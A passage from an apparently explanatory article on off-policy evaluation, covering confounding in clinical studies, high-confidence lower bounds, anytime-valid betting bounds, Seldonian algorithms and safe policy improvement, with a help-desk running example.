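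The gains were tiny in any case. The reward divides the disability score by six, so even 0.0101 equals only about 0.06 points on the disability scale, far below the one-point difference that Rhee treats as clinically important. Across about 450 training runs, the learning systems' own predictions of their advantage were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation, so a less careful evaluation that relied on those predictions would have reported much larger gains.

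As Rhee points out, an E-value is about factors missing from the data. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which suggests that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain it. But stroke severity was in the data, and the error came from how the evaluation handled it.

The E-value of 18.37 mostly reflects statistical significance and is a poor guide to how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the gain. An E-value is calculated from a risk ratio, but the gain is a difference between two average rewards. Rhee converted it by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential, which turns 0.06 points of disability into a risk ratio of about 9.4. Because the standard error shrinks as a study grows, the same gain with the same confounding would get a higher E-value in a larger study. Two other ways of calculating the standard error gave 36 and 302.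 Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably overstates the risk ratio.

### OVISS, and the case for using such estimates

The OVISS study, which Kalimouttou and colleagues published in 2025, used a better-established outcome. Their system recommends when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in patients with septic shock. Using records of more than 14,000 patients, they estimated that following its recommendations would reduce the odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

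Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praise the researchers for testing the system on three independent datasets and trying many variations of the analysis. But they list important factors that the system's 14 measurements left out, including antibiotics, bacterial culture results, whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection, and the use of other vasopressors. A doctor who starts vasopressin promptly may also give antibiotics sooner, so lives saved by the antibiotics could be wrongly attributed to vasopressin.

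The study's E-value was 1.46, so a hidden factor could explain the whole effect if it were associated with both the treatment and the outcome by risk ratios of 1.46 each. This figure uses the square root of the odds ratio to approximate the risk ratio, as is usual when the outcome is common. For the weaker end of the interval, the E-value is about 1.27, so a factor of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically compatible with no benefit. Prompt antibiotics could plausibly matter that much.

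Murray and colleagues also question the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added one each time the dose of another drug, norepinephrine, was reduced, so 20 reductions could cancel the penalty for a death. They add that the simple rules OVISS used for comparison start vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest, which makes the system look better.

Their last objection, that the benefit seems too large, is less persuasive. They point to randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs, which found a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. But an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which is inside that interval. The trials also mostly tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS is about when to start it.

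Despite these criticisms, Murray and colleagues defend off-policy evaluation as "necessary and appropriate" for generating hypotheses. No hospital could run a randomised trial of every possible rule for starting vasopressin, so researchers need a way to choose which to test. An estimate can help even if it gets the size of the benefit wrong, as long as the rules chosen with it are better on average than those researchers would otherwise have picked.

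Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that used this kind of learning from historical data. Forty-five relied entirely on historical data, and only three had tested their system in a prospective human trial. Three trials are too few to show how often a promising estimate leads to a real improvement.

Confounding can also make the wrong hypothesis look the most promising. In the hospital example, the estimates favour a trial of never giving the drug. The trial would reveal the mistake, but if 500 patients went without the drug, about 25 more of them would die than under current practice.

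The case for a trial is stronger when other evidence supports the same idea. Rhee found that the estimated benefit of statins was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones, and suggests looking at severe cases separately in future trials. But about 90% of patients got statins, leaving few untreated patients for comparison, and a related severity pattern appeared in the disability results but not for repeat strokes. The timing of vasopressin looks like a better candidate for a trial, because subgroup analyses of an earlier randomised trial and several observational studies also suggest that it matters.

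## How is an estimate turned into a guaranteed lower bound?

Even with correct propensities and no confounding, a candidate can look good by luck. If both of the help desk's replies worked 60% of the time, the candidate would be no better than the incumbent, but its estimated value would reach 0.68 in about 9% of logs with 1,000 cases.

A high-confidence lower bound limits this risk. It is calculated from the log without running the candidate, and the candidate's true value falls below it with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the desk gets a 95% lower bound to compare with the incumbent's 0.61.

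A quick lower bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors, which here is about 0.68 − 0.10 = 0.58. This assumes that the estimate is normally distributed, which is only approximately true and can be badly wrong when a few large weights dominate the log. Concentration inequalities give margins of error that hold for any sample size and any distribution, as long as the cases are independent and the values have a known range.

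### Two classical bounds

In IPS, each row contributes its weight times its reward, wr, which at the help desk lies between 0 and 8. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible value, b:

V(π) ≥ V̂ − b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

In a typical log of 1,000 cases, the estimate is 0.68 and the margin is 8 × √(3.00/2,000) = 0.31, so the lower bound is 0.68 − 0.31 = 0.37.

The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the variance of the observed values, s²:

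V(π) ≥ V̂ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here the two margins are 0.17 and 0.07, which gives a bound of 0.44. The range b now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so b matters much less in a long log.

Both bounds are well below 0.61. If we take the incumbent's value as known, a typical log needs about 19,600 cases for the lower bound to exceed that value with Hoeffding's inequality, 7,900 with empirical Bernstein, and 2,200 with the normal approximation. Even with that many cases, about half of all logs would give a lower bound below the incumbent's value, because the estimate is often below 0.68. To have a 90% chance of exceeding it with empirical Bernstein, the desk would need about 15,000 cases.

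The desk can manage with far fewer cases if it reduces the noise before applying the inequality. Suppose it uses the doubly robust estimate with the crude reward model that predicts 0.61 for every reply. The rows' values still span a range of 8, but their variance falls from 4.04 to 1.40. The empirical Bernstein bound rises to 0.51, and it would exceed 0.61 with about 3,800 cases. The bound holds even though the model is wrong, as long as the desk didn't fit the model on the same rows.

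### Cutting off the largest returns

The range is a far bigger problem when the candidate makes a sequence of decisions. In the conversations with five problems, the largest weight is 32,768 and the largest reward is 5, so b is 163,840. With a million conversations and a true value of 3.40, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about −197, and empirical Bernstein gives about 0.95.

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) removes the dependence on the largest possible weight. It replaces every weighted return above a chosen cut-off c with c, which makes the range c, and then applies the empirical Bernstein inequality to the results.

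Cutting off the returns, like capping the weights, can only bias the estimate downward, so any number below the average of the cut-off returns is also below the candidate's true value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the result "a safety certificate, not a symmetric standard error". The argument requires returns that are never negative, so the evaluator may have to shift and rescale them first.

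The bound also holds if the incumbent never sends B, because IPS then counts the missing rewards as zero, but a bound below 0.12 is useless.

For the million conversations, a cut-off of about 4,600 raises the bound from 0.95 to about 2.1, still well short of the incumbent's 3.05. With single replies, a cut-off doesn't help. The desk's large values all equal 8 and provide most of the estimate, so cutting them lowers the average by more than it reduces the margin.

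The evaluator has to choose the cut-off c without looking at the rows used to compute the bound, because otherwise the procedure would tend to pick a cut-off that looked best by chance. Thomas and colleagues use a random twentieth of the log to predict which c will give the highest bound, and compute the bound from the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) sets aside a fifth. Bottou and colleagues had earlier used a similar method for advertising, but they took the fifth-largest weight in the same data as their cut-off, so their bound is only approximate. They also set larger weights to zero instead of reducing them to the cut-off. In Thomas's tests on a simulated navigation task, the Bottou bound was lower than the Thomas bound in every experiment, even though its guarantee is weaker.

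Thomas and colleagues first tested their method on Mountain Car, with 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. They scaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest one in the data was only about 316, and the average was 0.191. They compared four 95% lower bounds:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Cut-off method | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
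| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Anderson's inequality depends on the largest value observed instead of the largest possible, so it does reasonably well here. It tends to be loose when there is no long tail. At the help desk it would give a lower bound of 0.34, slightly worse than Hoeffding's inequality.

The second test was about choosing advertisements. Thomas and colleagues, all three affiliated with the software company Adobe, fitted a simulator to data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. At each of 20 steps, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement, using 31 features of the user. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one 0.086. (They could measure this by running both policies in the simulator.)

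With 2 million trajectories from the existing policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's value was 0.077, just above the existing policy's value. They considered the improvement too small to justify switching, so they collected another 3 million trajectories, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They called the resulting plot of confidence levels "an exceptionally compelling argument" for deploying the new policy.

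The test shows that the method can detect a 12% improvement from a realistic amount of data, perhaps a week or two of traffic. It isn't evidence that the new policy would have worked on the real website, because the simulator generated both the log and the true values. A real site would also have holidays, new products and visitors whose responses change from month to month.

In a similar test in his dissertation, Thomas needed only 100,000 trajectories. The existing policy's click rate was 0.432%. The new policy's true rate was 0.496%, and the lower bound on that rate was 0.447%. This test used a form of per-decision weighting, which is less noisy.

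### Student's t-test and the bootstrap

Guarantees that hold for every distribution are usually too cautious for the distribution at hand, so Thomas also considers approximate bounds. One uses the t-test, which assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. Another uses the bootstrap, which resamples the log with replacement thousands of times and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of the resulting averages. Thomas uses the BCa version, which corrects for bias and skew.

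To see how often these bounds are wrong, he computed them a million times for each sample size, using samples from a skewed distribution with a long upper tail. The exact bounds were never above the true mean, although a 95% bound is allowed to be too high 5% of the time. The t-test's error rate was well below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5% for most sample sizes.

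The t-test is conservative here because the skew is toward large values. When a log happens to contain few large values, the estimate is too low. When it contains many, the estimate is too high, but the estimated variance is also too high, which widens the margin. At the help desk, the normal approximation's lower bound should exceed the true value in about 4% of logs, so the desk could reasonably rely on it.

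Combining the bootstrap with self-normalised weights gave the highest lower bounds in Thomas's comparisons, but these bounds can be dangerously high when there is little data. A self-normalised estimate then stays close to the incumbent's value, so if the candidate is much worse, the bound can exceed the candidate's true value far more than 5% of the time. Thomas found this in some of the navigation tests.

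He argues that the bound still rarely exceeds the incumbent's value, so it seldom makes a worse candidate look like an improvement. That is fair if the desk will only accept an improvement. But if the candidate is much cheaper to run, the desk might accept any success rate above 0.55. A candidate with a true value of 0.50 could then pass because its bound mostly reflects the incumbent's 0.61.

### Bounds for self-normalised estimates

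With the self-normalised standard error of 0.037, the normal approximation gives the help desk a lower bound of 0.62, which is above the incumbent's value even with only 1,000 cases. A rigorous bound is harder to get because the classical inequalities apply to averages of independent values, and here every row is divided by the same random sum of weights.

Kuzborskij and colleagues prove a bound of the form

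V(π) ≥ B × (V̂ − ε) − √(x / 2n)

which holds with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ. To find ε, they simulate new actions from the incumbent's probabilities and measure how much replacing one row's weight could change the estimate. The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for the bias of self-normalising. Both calculations require the incumbent's probabilities for every action, including the ones it didn't take.

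The bound was tested on simulated logs of 10,000 rows with an effective sample size of 655. It never exceeded the true value in 100 repetitions, and at low error probabilities it was considerably tighter than three other guaranteed bounds. An approximate method called empirical likelihood came much closer to the true value, but exceeded it more often than its stated confidence level allows.

The theorem covers only tasks in which each situation has exactly one right action, which earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0. That suits classification but not the help desk, where both replies might solve a customer's problem. Even if we ignore this condition, the formula gives a lower bound of only about 0.15 for the help desk, which is worse than the bound from Hoeffding's inequality. The margin depends only on the weights, so it doesn't shrink when the outcomes vary little.

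### Checking the log as it grows

In the advertising test, Thomas and colleagues looked at the bound after 2 million trajectories, decided that it was too low, and collected more. This undermines the guarantee, because a 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at one sample size chosen in advance, and each additional check adds another chance of error. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, someone who keeps checking an ordinary bound will eventually see it exceed the incumbent's value.

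*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) solves this with bounds that are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. The bound has at most a δ probability of ever exceeding the true value, so the desk can check it after every customer and promote the candidate as soon as the bound exceeds 0.61. The paper extends *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), which called this use "gated deployment".

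The method is easiest to understand as a betting game. To test whether the candidate's value could be as low as 0.61, a gambler starts with £1 and bets that it is higher. After each row, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(wr − 0.61)

where λ is the size of the bet, small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If the true value is 0.61 or less, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability of ever reaching £20 to 1/20. If the gambler does reach £20, the desk can reject 0.61 with 95% confidence. The lower bound is the smallest value that the desk can't reject in this way.

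With λ = 0.02, each success with reply B raises the gambler's wealth by about 15%, each success with A lowers it by 0.8%, and each failure lowers it by 1.2%. In a typical log, the £1 grows to about £1.90 after 1,000 cases and reaches £20 after about 4,550. This guarantee holds however often the desk checks, and it needs fewer cases than the empirical Bernstein bound, which is valid for only one check.

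The gambler may change λ from row to row, as long as each bet depends only on earlier rows. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also use a reward model to reduce noise, but they limit its predictions when the weight is large. Otherwise, a wrong prediction multiplied by a large weight could lose more than the gambler's whole stake. In simulations with a fixed sample size, their intervals were much narrower than those from the 2015 cut-off method.

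They also show how to bound the difference between two policies directly, so the desk doesn't have to treat the incumbent's 0.61 as known. Each row then contributes wr − r. At the help desk, the variance of this difference is 3.75, slightly less than the 4.04 for the candidate alone, because a lucky run of successes raises both estimates.

### Choosing the size of the bet

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derive a closely related bound for a single look. Written for rewards instead of costs, it is

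V(π) ≥ (1/λ) [exp((1/n) Σ ln(1 + λwᵢrᵢ) − ln(1/δ)/n) − 1]

The logarithm dampens large weighted rewards without a sharp cut-off. The formula is simple to compute and doesn't require a largest possible weight, but the evaluator must fix λ in advance, and the choice matters a lot:

| Method | Typical 95% bound at 1,000 cases | Cases needed to clear 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.37 | 19,600 |
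| Empirical Bernstein | 0.44 | 7,900 |
| Empirical Bernstein, doubly robust | 0.51 | 3,800 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.02 | 0.49 | 4,550 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.05 | 0.54 | Never |
| Normal approximation, IPS | 0.58 | 2,200 |
| Normal approximation, self-normalised | 0.62 | 770 |

Increasing λ from 0.02 to 0.05 raises the bound at 1,000 cases. But the stronger smoothing adds bias, so in a typical log the bound stays at or below 0.60 no matter how many cases the desk collects.

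Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, avoid having to choose λ by dividing the gambler's £1 among bets of every possible size. The best of these bets soon makes up most of the total, so the combined wealth grows almost as fast as if the gambler had known the right λ from the start. They prove that the gap between the bound and the true value scales with the standard deviation of the weighted rewards, up to a logarithmic factor, even if the weights are unbounded.

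In a small problem, this convenience means that more cases are needed. The simplified version that Ryu and colleagues used in their experiments divides the best bet's wealth by √(π(n + 1)), where π is the number 3.14. At the help desk, this version would need about 12,600 cases for its lower bound to exceed 0.61. The empirical Bernstein bound needs fewer because it uses the known maximum weight of 8. The new bound is more attractive when the largest possible weight is unknown or very large.

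*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) gives guarantees even when the weighted rewards have infinite variance, although the error then shrinks more slowly as more data are logged. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses the bounds of Waudby-Smith and colleagues to pick the best of several policies while data are still being collected. When a search covers many policies, one of them is likely to look good by chance.

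### What the stated confidence leaves out

The 95% in a 95% bound is how often the procedure gives a valid bound over many logs, provided its assumptions hold. A bound of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that this candidate has a 95% chance of being better than 0.62.

Confounding violates those assumptions. In the hospital log that omitted how ill the patients were, the estimated survival rate for never giving the drug was 0.74, but the true rate was 0.65. The largest weight is 2, so with 1,000 patients Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of 0.66, which is already above the true rate. With 10,000 patients the bound would be about 0.72. That is above the 0.70 survival rate under current practice, so withholding the drug would appear guaranteed to improve survival when it would actually reduce it.

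The margin of error doesn't allow for mistakes in the propensities either. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) points out that bounds based on importance weights need known or logged propensities. A hospital that estimates them from its records can still calculate a bound, but it can't claim the stated confidence. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes high-confidence evaluation as still "relatively underdeveloped" and mentions work from 2024 on confidence intervals that allow for unobserved confounding.

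The bound also applies to the conditions under which the incumbent collected the log. Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated an abrupt change after 1,000 cases, and their betting bound failed to cover the true average. They offer another bound that remains valid when the candidate's value changes over time, but it covers the average over the log so far. Suppose reply B worked well for nine months and stopped working in the tenth, when the company redesigned its website. The ten-month average could still be high and the bound correct, but promoting the candidate now would be a mistake.

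A bound can also be valid when the reward measures the wrong thing. The help desk might count a problem as solved if the customer doesn't write again within a week. If reply B is so confusing that people give up, its recorded success rate will be high. The desk could then show with 95% confidence that the candidate reduces follow-up messages, even though it leaves more customers with unsolved problems.

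Finally, an average can hide harm to a particular group. Suppose 5% of customers use screen readers that can't open the menu in reply B. For them, B never works and A works 60% of the time. B can still have an overall success rate of 70% if it works for 74% of everyone else. The candidate's value is still 0.68, but the success rate among screen-reader users falls from 0.54 to 0.12.

The desk could compute a separate estimate for this group if it recorded who uses a screen reader. But 1,000 cases would include only about 50 such customers, and about five of them would have received B. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also derive bounds for the whole distribution of rewards. For a reward such as a patient's recovery time, these bounds can show whether a candidate with a good average produces more very bad outcomes. They don't help the desk, because when every reward is 0 or 1, the average already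 determines the whole distribution.

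## How can a better policy be chosen while limiting the risk of a worse one?

The bounds in the previous section cover a single candidate that the desk picked before looking at the log. Developers usually have several candidates, or a learning algorithm that searches through millions. Suppose the help desk tests 20 candidates at the 5% level, and all of them are very slightly worse than the incumbent. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about

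1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so the desk would promote a worse system almost two times out of three, even though each test on its own has the stated error rate. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

Tests on the same log are rarely independent. Twenty candidates that all favour reply B would mostly pass or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one passes wrongly. But the desk can't count on that, and without further assumptions the only guaranteed limit on this chance is 20 × 5% = 100%.

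The highest of several estimates also tends to be too high. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of our candidate's estimated advantage over the incumbent is about 6 percentage points. If 20 equally good candidates had independent errors of that size, the one with the highest estimate would on average appear about 11 percentage points better than it is.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the candidates, so each of the 20 gets 0.25%. The margin grows from 1.645 to 2.81 standard errors, and offsetting that increase takes about 2.9 times as many cases. For a million candidates, it would take only about 10 times as many, but the normal approximation is unreliable that far into the tail.

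### Search on one part of the log, test on the other

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid the correction by testing only one policy. The user sets a minimum value, such as the incumbent's 0.61, and a permitted error rate δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the log aside for searching and keep the rest for testing.
2. In the search part, look for the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass the test. If there are none, take the policy with the highest predicted lower bound.
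3. Compute that policy's lower bound from the test part. If it reaches the minimum, return the policy. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The search can try any number of policies because it doesn't use the test data. "No Solution Found" means that the evidence for the policy was too weak, not that the policy is bad. But a developer who then adjusts the policy and tests it again on the same test data brings back the multiple comparisons problem.

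Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it returns a policy that performs below the minimum with probability at most δ, assuming only that the environment's rules stay the same over time. Their algorithm is safe when it uses the cut-off bound from the previous section. With a t-test or the bootstrap it is "semi-safe", because it also relies on a false but reasonable assumption, such as that the average is normally distributed. They rightly argue that this extra assumption may matter little if the environment is changing anyway, but the two errors can still add up.

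In the Mountain Car simulation, the safe version never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories. With 900 it could find improvements, and with 5,000 all three versions reached an optimal policy.

Thomas and colleagues also ran the algorithm repeatedly, using the best approved policy to collect more data. They tested this on a small grid, Mountain Car and an advertising problem based on data from a Fortune 20 company. The bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. With δ at 5%, the rate of wrongly approved policies across all versions was below 0.6% in Mountain Car and zero in the other two problems. The advertising result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten runs, and ten runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of about 25%.

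The repeated version reuses old test data, even though those data influenced which policies it tried later. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect the safe bound to be conservative enough to outweigh it. *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) instead uses new test data in each round. This keeps each test valid, but the chances of error still accumulate. Over twenty rounds of independent tests on slightly worse policies, the chance of at least one error is the 64% given above, so a developer who plans many rounds has to allow a smaller chance of error in each.

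### Several requirements at once

A higher average reward is seldom the only thing a user wants. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a more general framework, which they published in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The designer looks for an algorithm a that does as well as possible on the main objective while satisfying

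Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every requirement i

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and gᵢ is a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when the policy violates requirement i. The user chooses each gᵢ and its permitted error δᵢ. The help desk could require that the success rate not fall, either overall or among customers who use screen readers. With only about five B outcomes from such customers in 1,000 cases, the algorithm would probably return "No Solution Found".

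In one experiment with a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and the user required that dangerously low blood sugar not become more common. A standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that made it more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. It was safer partly because it left the treatment unchanged when it had too little data, whereas the standard algorithm always changed it.

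The same framework can limit unfairness in predictions. UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers' own account of the work, describes an experiment that predicted the grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. With three standard methods, the average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 grade points, to the disadvantage of women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within the user's limit of 0.05.

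Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a requirement can't prevent harm that nobody thought to specify. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate a policy that somebody else trained. A desk that buys its candidate policy from a supplier could still run the safety test, but only to accept or reject the policy as it is.

### Copy the incumbent where data are thin

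Accepting or rejecting a whole policy is wasteful if the evidence is strong for some of its changes and weak for others. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, decide separately for each action in each situation. (The baseline is the incumbent, and "bootstrapping" here means falling back on it, not resampling the log.)

The SPIBB method counts how often each action appears in the log in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the incumbent policy's probability for that action. It assigns all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated long-run value.

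Suppose the help desk's incumbent sends A to 88% of customers, B to 10% and a third reply, C, to 2%. In 1,000 cases, C appears about 20 times. With a threshold of 50, the new policy keeps sending C to 2% of customers and sends B to the other 98%. With a threshold of 200, B is also too rare to change, so the new policy is the same as the incumbent.

The guarantee has the form

V(new policy) ≥ V(incumbent) − ζ

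with probability at least 1 − δ. The permitted loss ζ is

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] × √((2/N) ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)) − estimated gain

where V_max is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount factor, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A higher threshold makes ζ smaller but leaves fewer actions that the new policy may change.

The formula is far too conservative to use in practice. The paper's first test problem is a grid with 25 squares, four directions of movement and a discount factor of 0.95. Total rewards lie between 0 and 1, but with δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20, the first term of ζ is about 128. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 130 million observations of every action in every square. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise calls the amount of data needed for such guarantees substantial. Researchers therefore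 usually set the threshold by hand, so support for SPIBB comes mainly from experiments.

In those experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs for each setting and looked at the worst 1% of results as well as the average. On the grid, the incumbent's value was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Ordinary learning improved on the incumbent on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large logs, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the log and happened to turn out well. SPIBB stayed above the incumbent even in the worst 1% of cases, except that it fell slightly below it with low thresholds and logs of only ten trajectories.

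On randomly generated problems with 50 states, every method except SPIBB was unsafe in the worst 1% of cases when the incumbent was already very good. When the incumbent was poor, SPIBB was too cautious on small logs, and ordinary learning did better. For a simulated helicopter task, the researchers combined SPIBB with a neural network and estimated the counts from similar states. The standard network did worse than the incumbent on average. The SPIBB version did better than the incumbent on average, and also in the worst 10% of runs when the count threshold was at least 8.

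A variant lets the new policy reduce the probability of a rarely observed action but not increase it. The variant loses the formal guarantee but usually worked better than the original method in the tests, probably because the actions an incumbent policy rarely chooses tend to be worse. It did slightly worse than the original when the logged actions were chosen at random.

SPIBB needs the probability that the incumbent policy takes each action, which a hospital wouldn't have for its doctors. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds when these probabilities are estimated from the log.

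### Mixing the candidate with the incumbent

Another way to stay close to the incumbent is to follow the candidate only some of the time. A mixed policy follows the candidate with probability α and the incumbent otherwise:

μ(a | x) = απ(a | x) + (1 − α)π₀(a | x)

With α = 0.1, the help desk would send A with probability 0.83 and solve 61.7% of problems instead of 61%. If B turned out never to work, the full candidate would be 42 percentage points worse than the incumbent, but the mixture would be only 4.2 points worse.

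It might seem that such a small change would also need less evidence. In the paired comparison from the previous section, each logged case contributes wr − r. For the mixture this is

[αw + (1 − α)]r − r = α(w − 1)r

so α multiplies both the gain and the noise, and cancels. The variance of (w − 1)r is 3.75 and the candidate's gain is 0.07. By the normal approximation, a typical log shows an improvement once it has

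n = 1.645² × 3.75 / 0.07² ≈ 2,070

cases, whatever the mixture. Exact bounds behave in the same way, because the range of the differences also shrinks in proportion to α. Mixing therefore limits the harm but doesn't speed up the proof.

Comparing the mixture with a fixed value of 0.61 requires far more cases. With α = 0.1, the desk would need about 15,500, because the gain is tiny and the comparison still includes chance variation in the incumbent's outcomes.

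In conversations with several replies, α does not cancel if the desk chooses a system at random for each reply, because the smaller weights multiply to a much smaller product. For the five unrelated problems, per-decision weighting would need roughly 250,000 conversations to show that the full candidate is better. (The normal approximation is unreliable with weights this large, so the true number could be quite different.) A mixture with α = 0.1 would need about 3,300, although its gain is only 0.035 solved problems per conversation instead of 0.35. If the desk chose one system at random for each whole conversation, α would cancel again.

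Mixing can also help the search for a better policy. With little data, a search tends to find policies that look excellent by chance and then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore search only among mixtures and choose α by cross-validation. In Mountain Car, this reduced the data needed for a safe improvement from 900 trajectories to 400.

### The cost of caution

Safe methods often keep the baseline policy instead of choosing a new one. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, write that existing methods do this "too often" because their tests are weak and they try too few candidates. Experiments by Laroche and colleagues support this. Two rival methods relied on safety tests that failed every time, and High Confidence Policy Improvement did best with δ = 0.9, which permits a 90% chance of error.

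According to UMass, an algorithm has to be able to report failure, because returning a policy when it can't meet the user's requirements would make its guarantee worthless. The user may ask for something impossible, such as several definitions of fairness that can't all hold at once, or may demand high confidence from very little data.

That justifies having the option to keep the incumbent, but not using it more than necessary. The help desk solves about 70 fewer problems for every 1,000 customers while it keeps the incumbent, and a better test would detect the improvement sooner. The table compares four tests at the 5% level, using paired comparisons and the normal approximation. The doubly robust tests use the crude reward model that predicts 0.61 for every reply.

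| Test | Chance that the candidate passes with 1,000 cases | Cases needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate on four-fifths of the log, IPS | 27% | 8,200 |
| One candidate on four-fifths of the log, doubly robust | 57% | 2,600 |
| 20 candidates on the whole log, Bonferroni, IPS | 5% | 12,800 |
| 20 candidates on the whole log, Bonferroni, doubly robust | 22% | 4,100 |

The first two rows assume that the search picks the right candidate, which is optimistic when it has only 200 cases to work with.

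Cho and colleagues make both kinds of improvement. They use a doubly robust method to estimate each candidate's difference from the incumbent directly, and they test several candidates together. Their correction accounts for how strongly the candidates' estimates are correlated, so similar candidates require a smaller correction than under Bonferroni. In exchange, the guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples.

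Splitting the log also leaves less data for each step. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole log for both searching and testing. It adds random noise to each candidate's lower bound and to the pass mark, then shortlists the candidates that still pass. The noise limits how much any one row can affect the shortlist, so the search can't closely fit chance patterns in the log. The method then tests the shortlist on the same log, with a slightly stricter error rate and a correction only for the shortlisted candidates.

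They applied this to 2,949 policies for choosing who gets text messages from a technology company. A policy had to keep at least as many users while raising messaging costs by no more than half. With 12,000 cases and bounds valid at any sample size, the method found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with at most 34% for splitting or Bonferroni. It made no errors when judged against estimated values, since the true values were unknown. In a simulation with 2,500 policies and clearer differences between them, the new method succeeded in only 20% of runs, compared with 54% for Bonferroni. The new method's added noise is therefore worthwhile only when effects are small compared with the noise already in the data.

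The algorithm in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the search data to find a set of policies that all look nearly optimal. It follows these policies in cases where they agree and otherwise keeps the incumbent's action. It tries several degrees of caution, then uses the test data to check whether any of the resulting policies beats the incumbent, with a Bonferroni correction.

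In simulations with at least 1,000 cases, this method found improvements more often than High Confidence Policy Improvement did and kept the error rate at or below 5%. With 500 cases or fewer, testing the policy with the highest estimated value worked better. The method gains by separating the cases where the best action is clear from those where it isn't, so it wouldn't help our desk, whose customers are all alike.

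Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, 2025) reduce the data that SPIBB needs for sequences of decisions by pooling observations from situations governed by the same unknown probabilities. If a robot's motor fails equally often in ten configurations, observations from all ten count towards the threshold for each. Together with a step that removes actions the best policy would never use, this cut the data requirement by "multiple orders of magnitude" in their tests. The user has to know in advance which probabilities are the same. If the motor fails more often in one configuration, pooling hides the difference and the guarantee no longer holds.

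## Do these methods work for language models and agents?

So far the help desk has chosen between two fixed replies. If the incumbent and the candidate are instead language models that write each reply from scratch, the candidate would probably never write exactly what the customer received in any of 1,000 logged messages. With no matched cases to count, the evaluator has to weight each logged reply using the probability that each model would write it.

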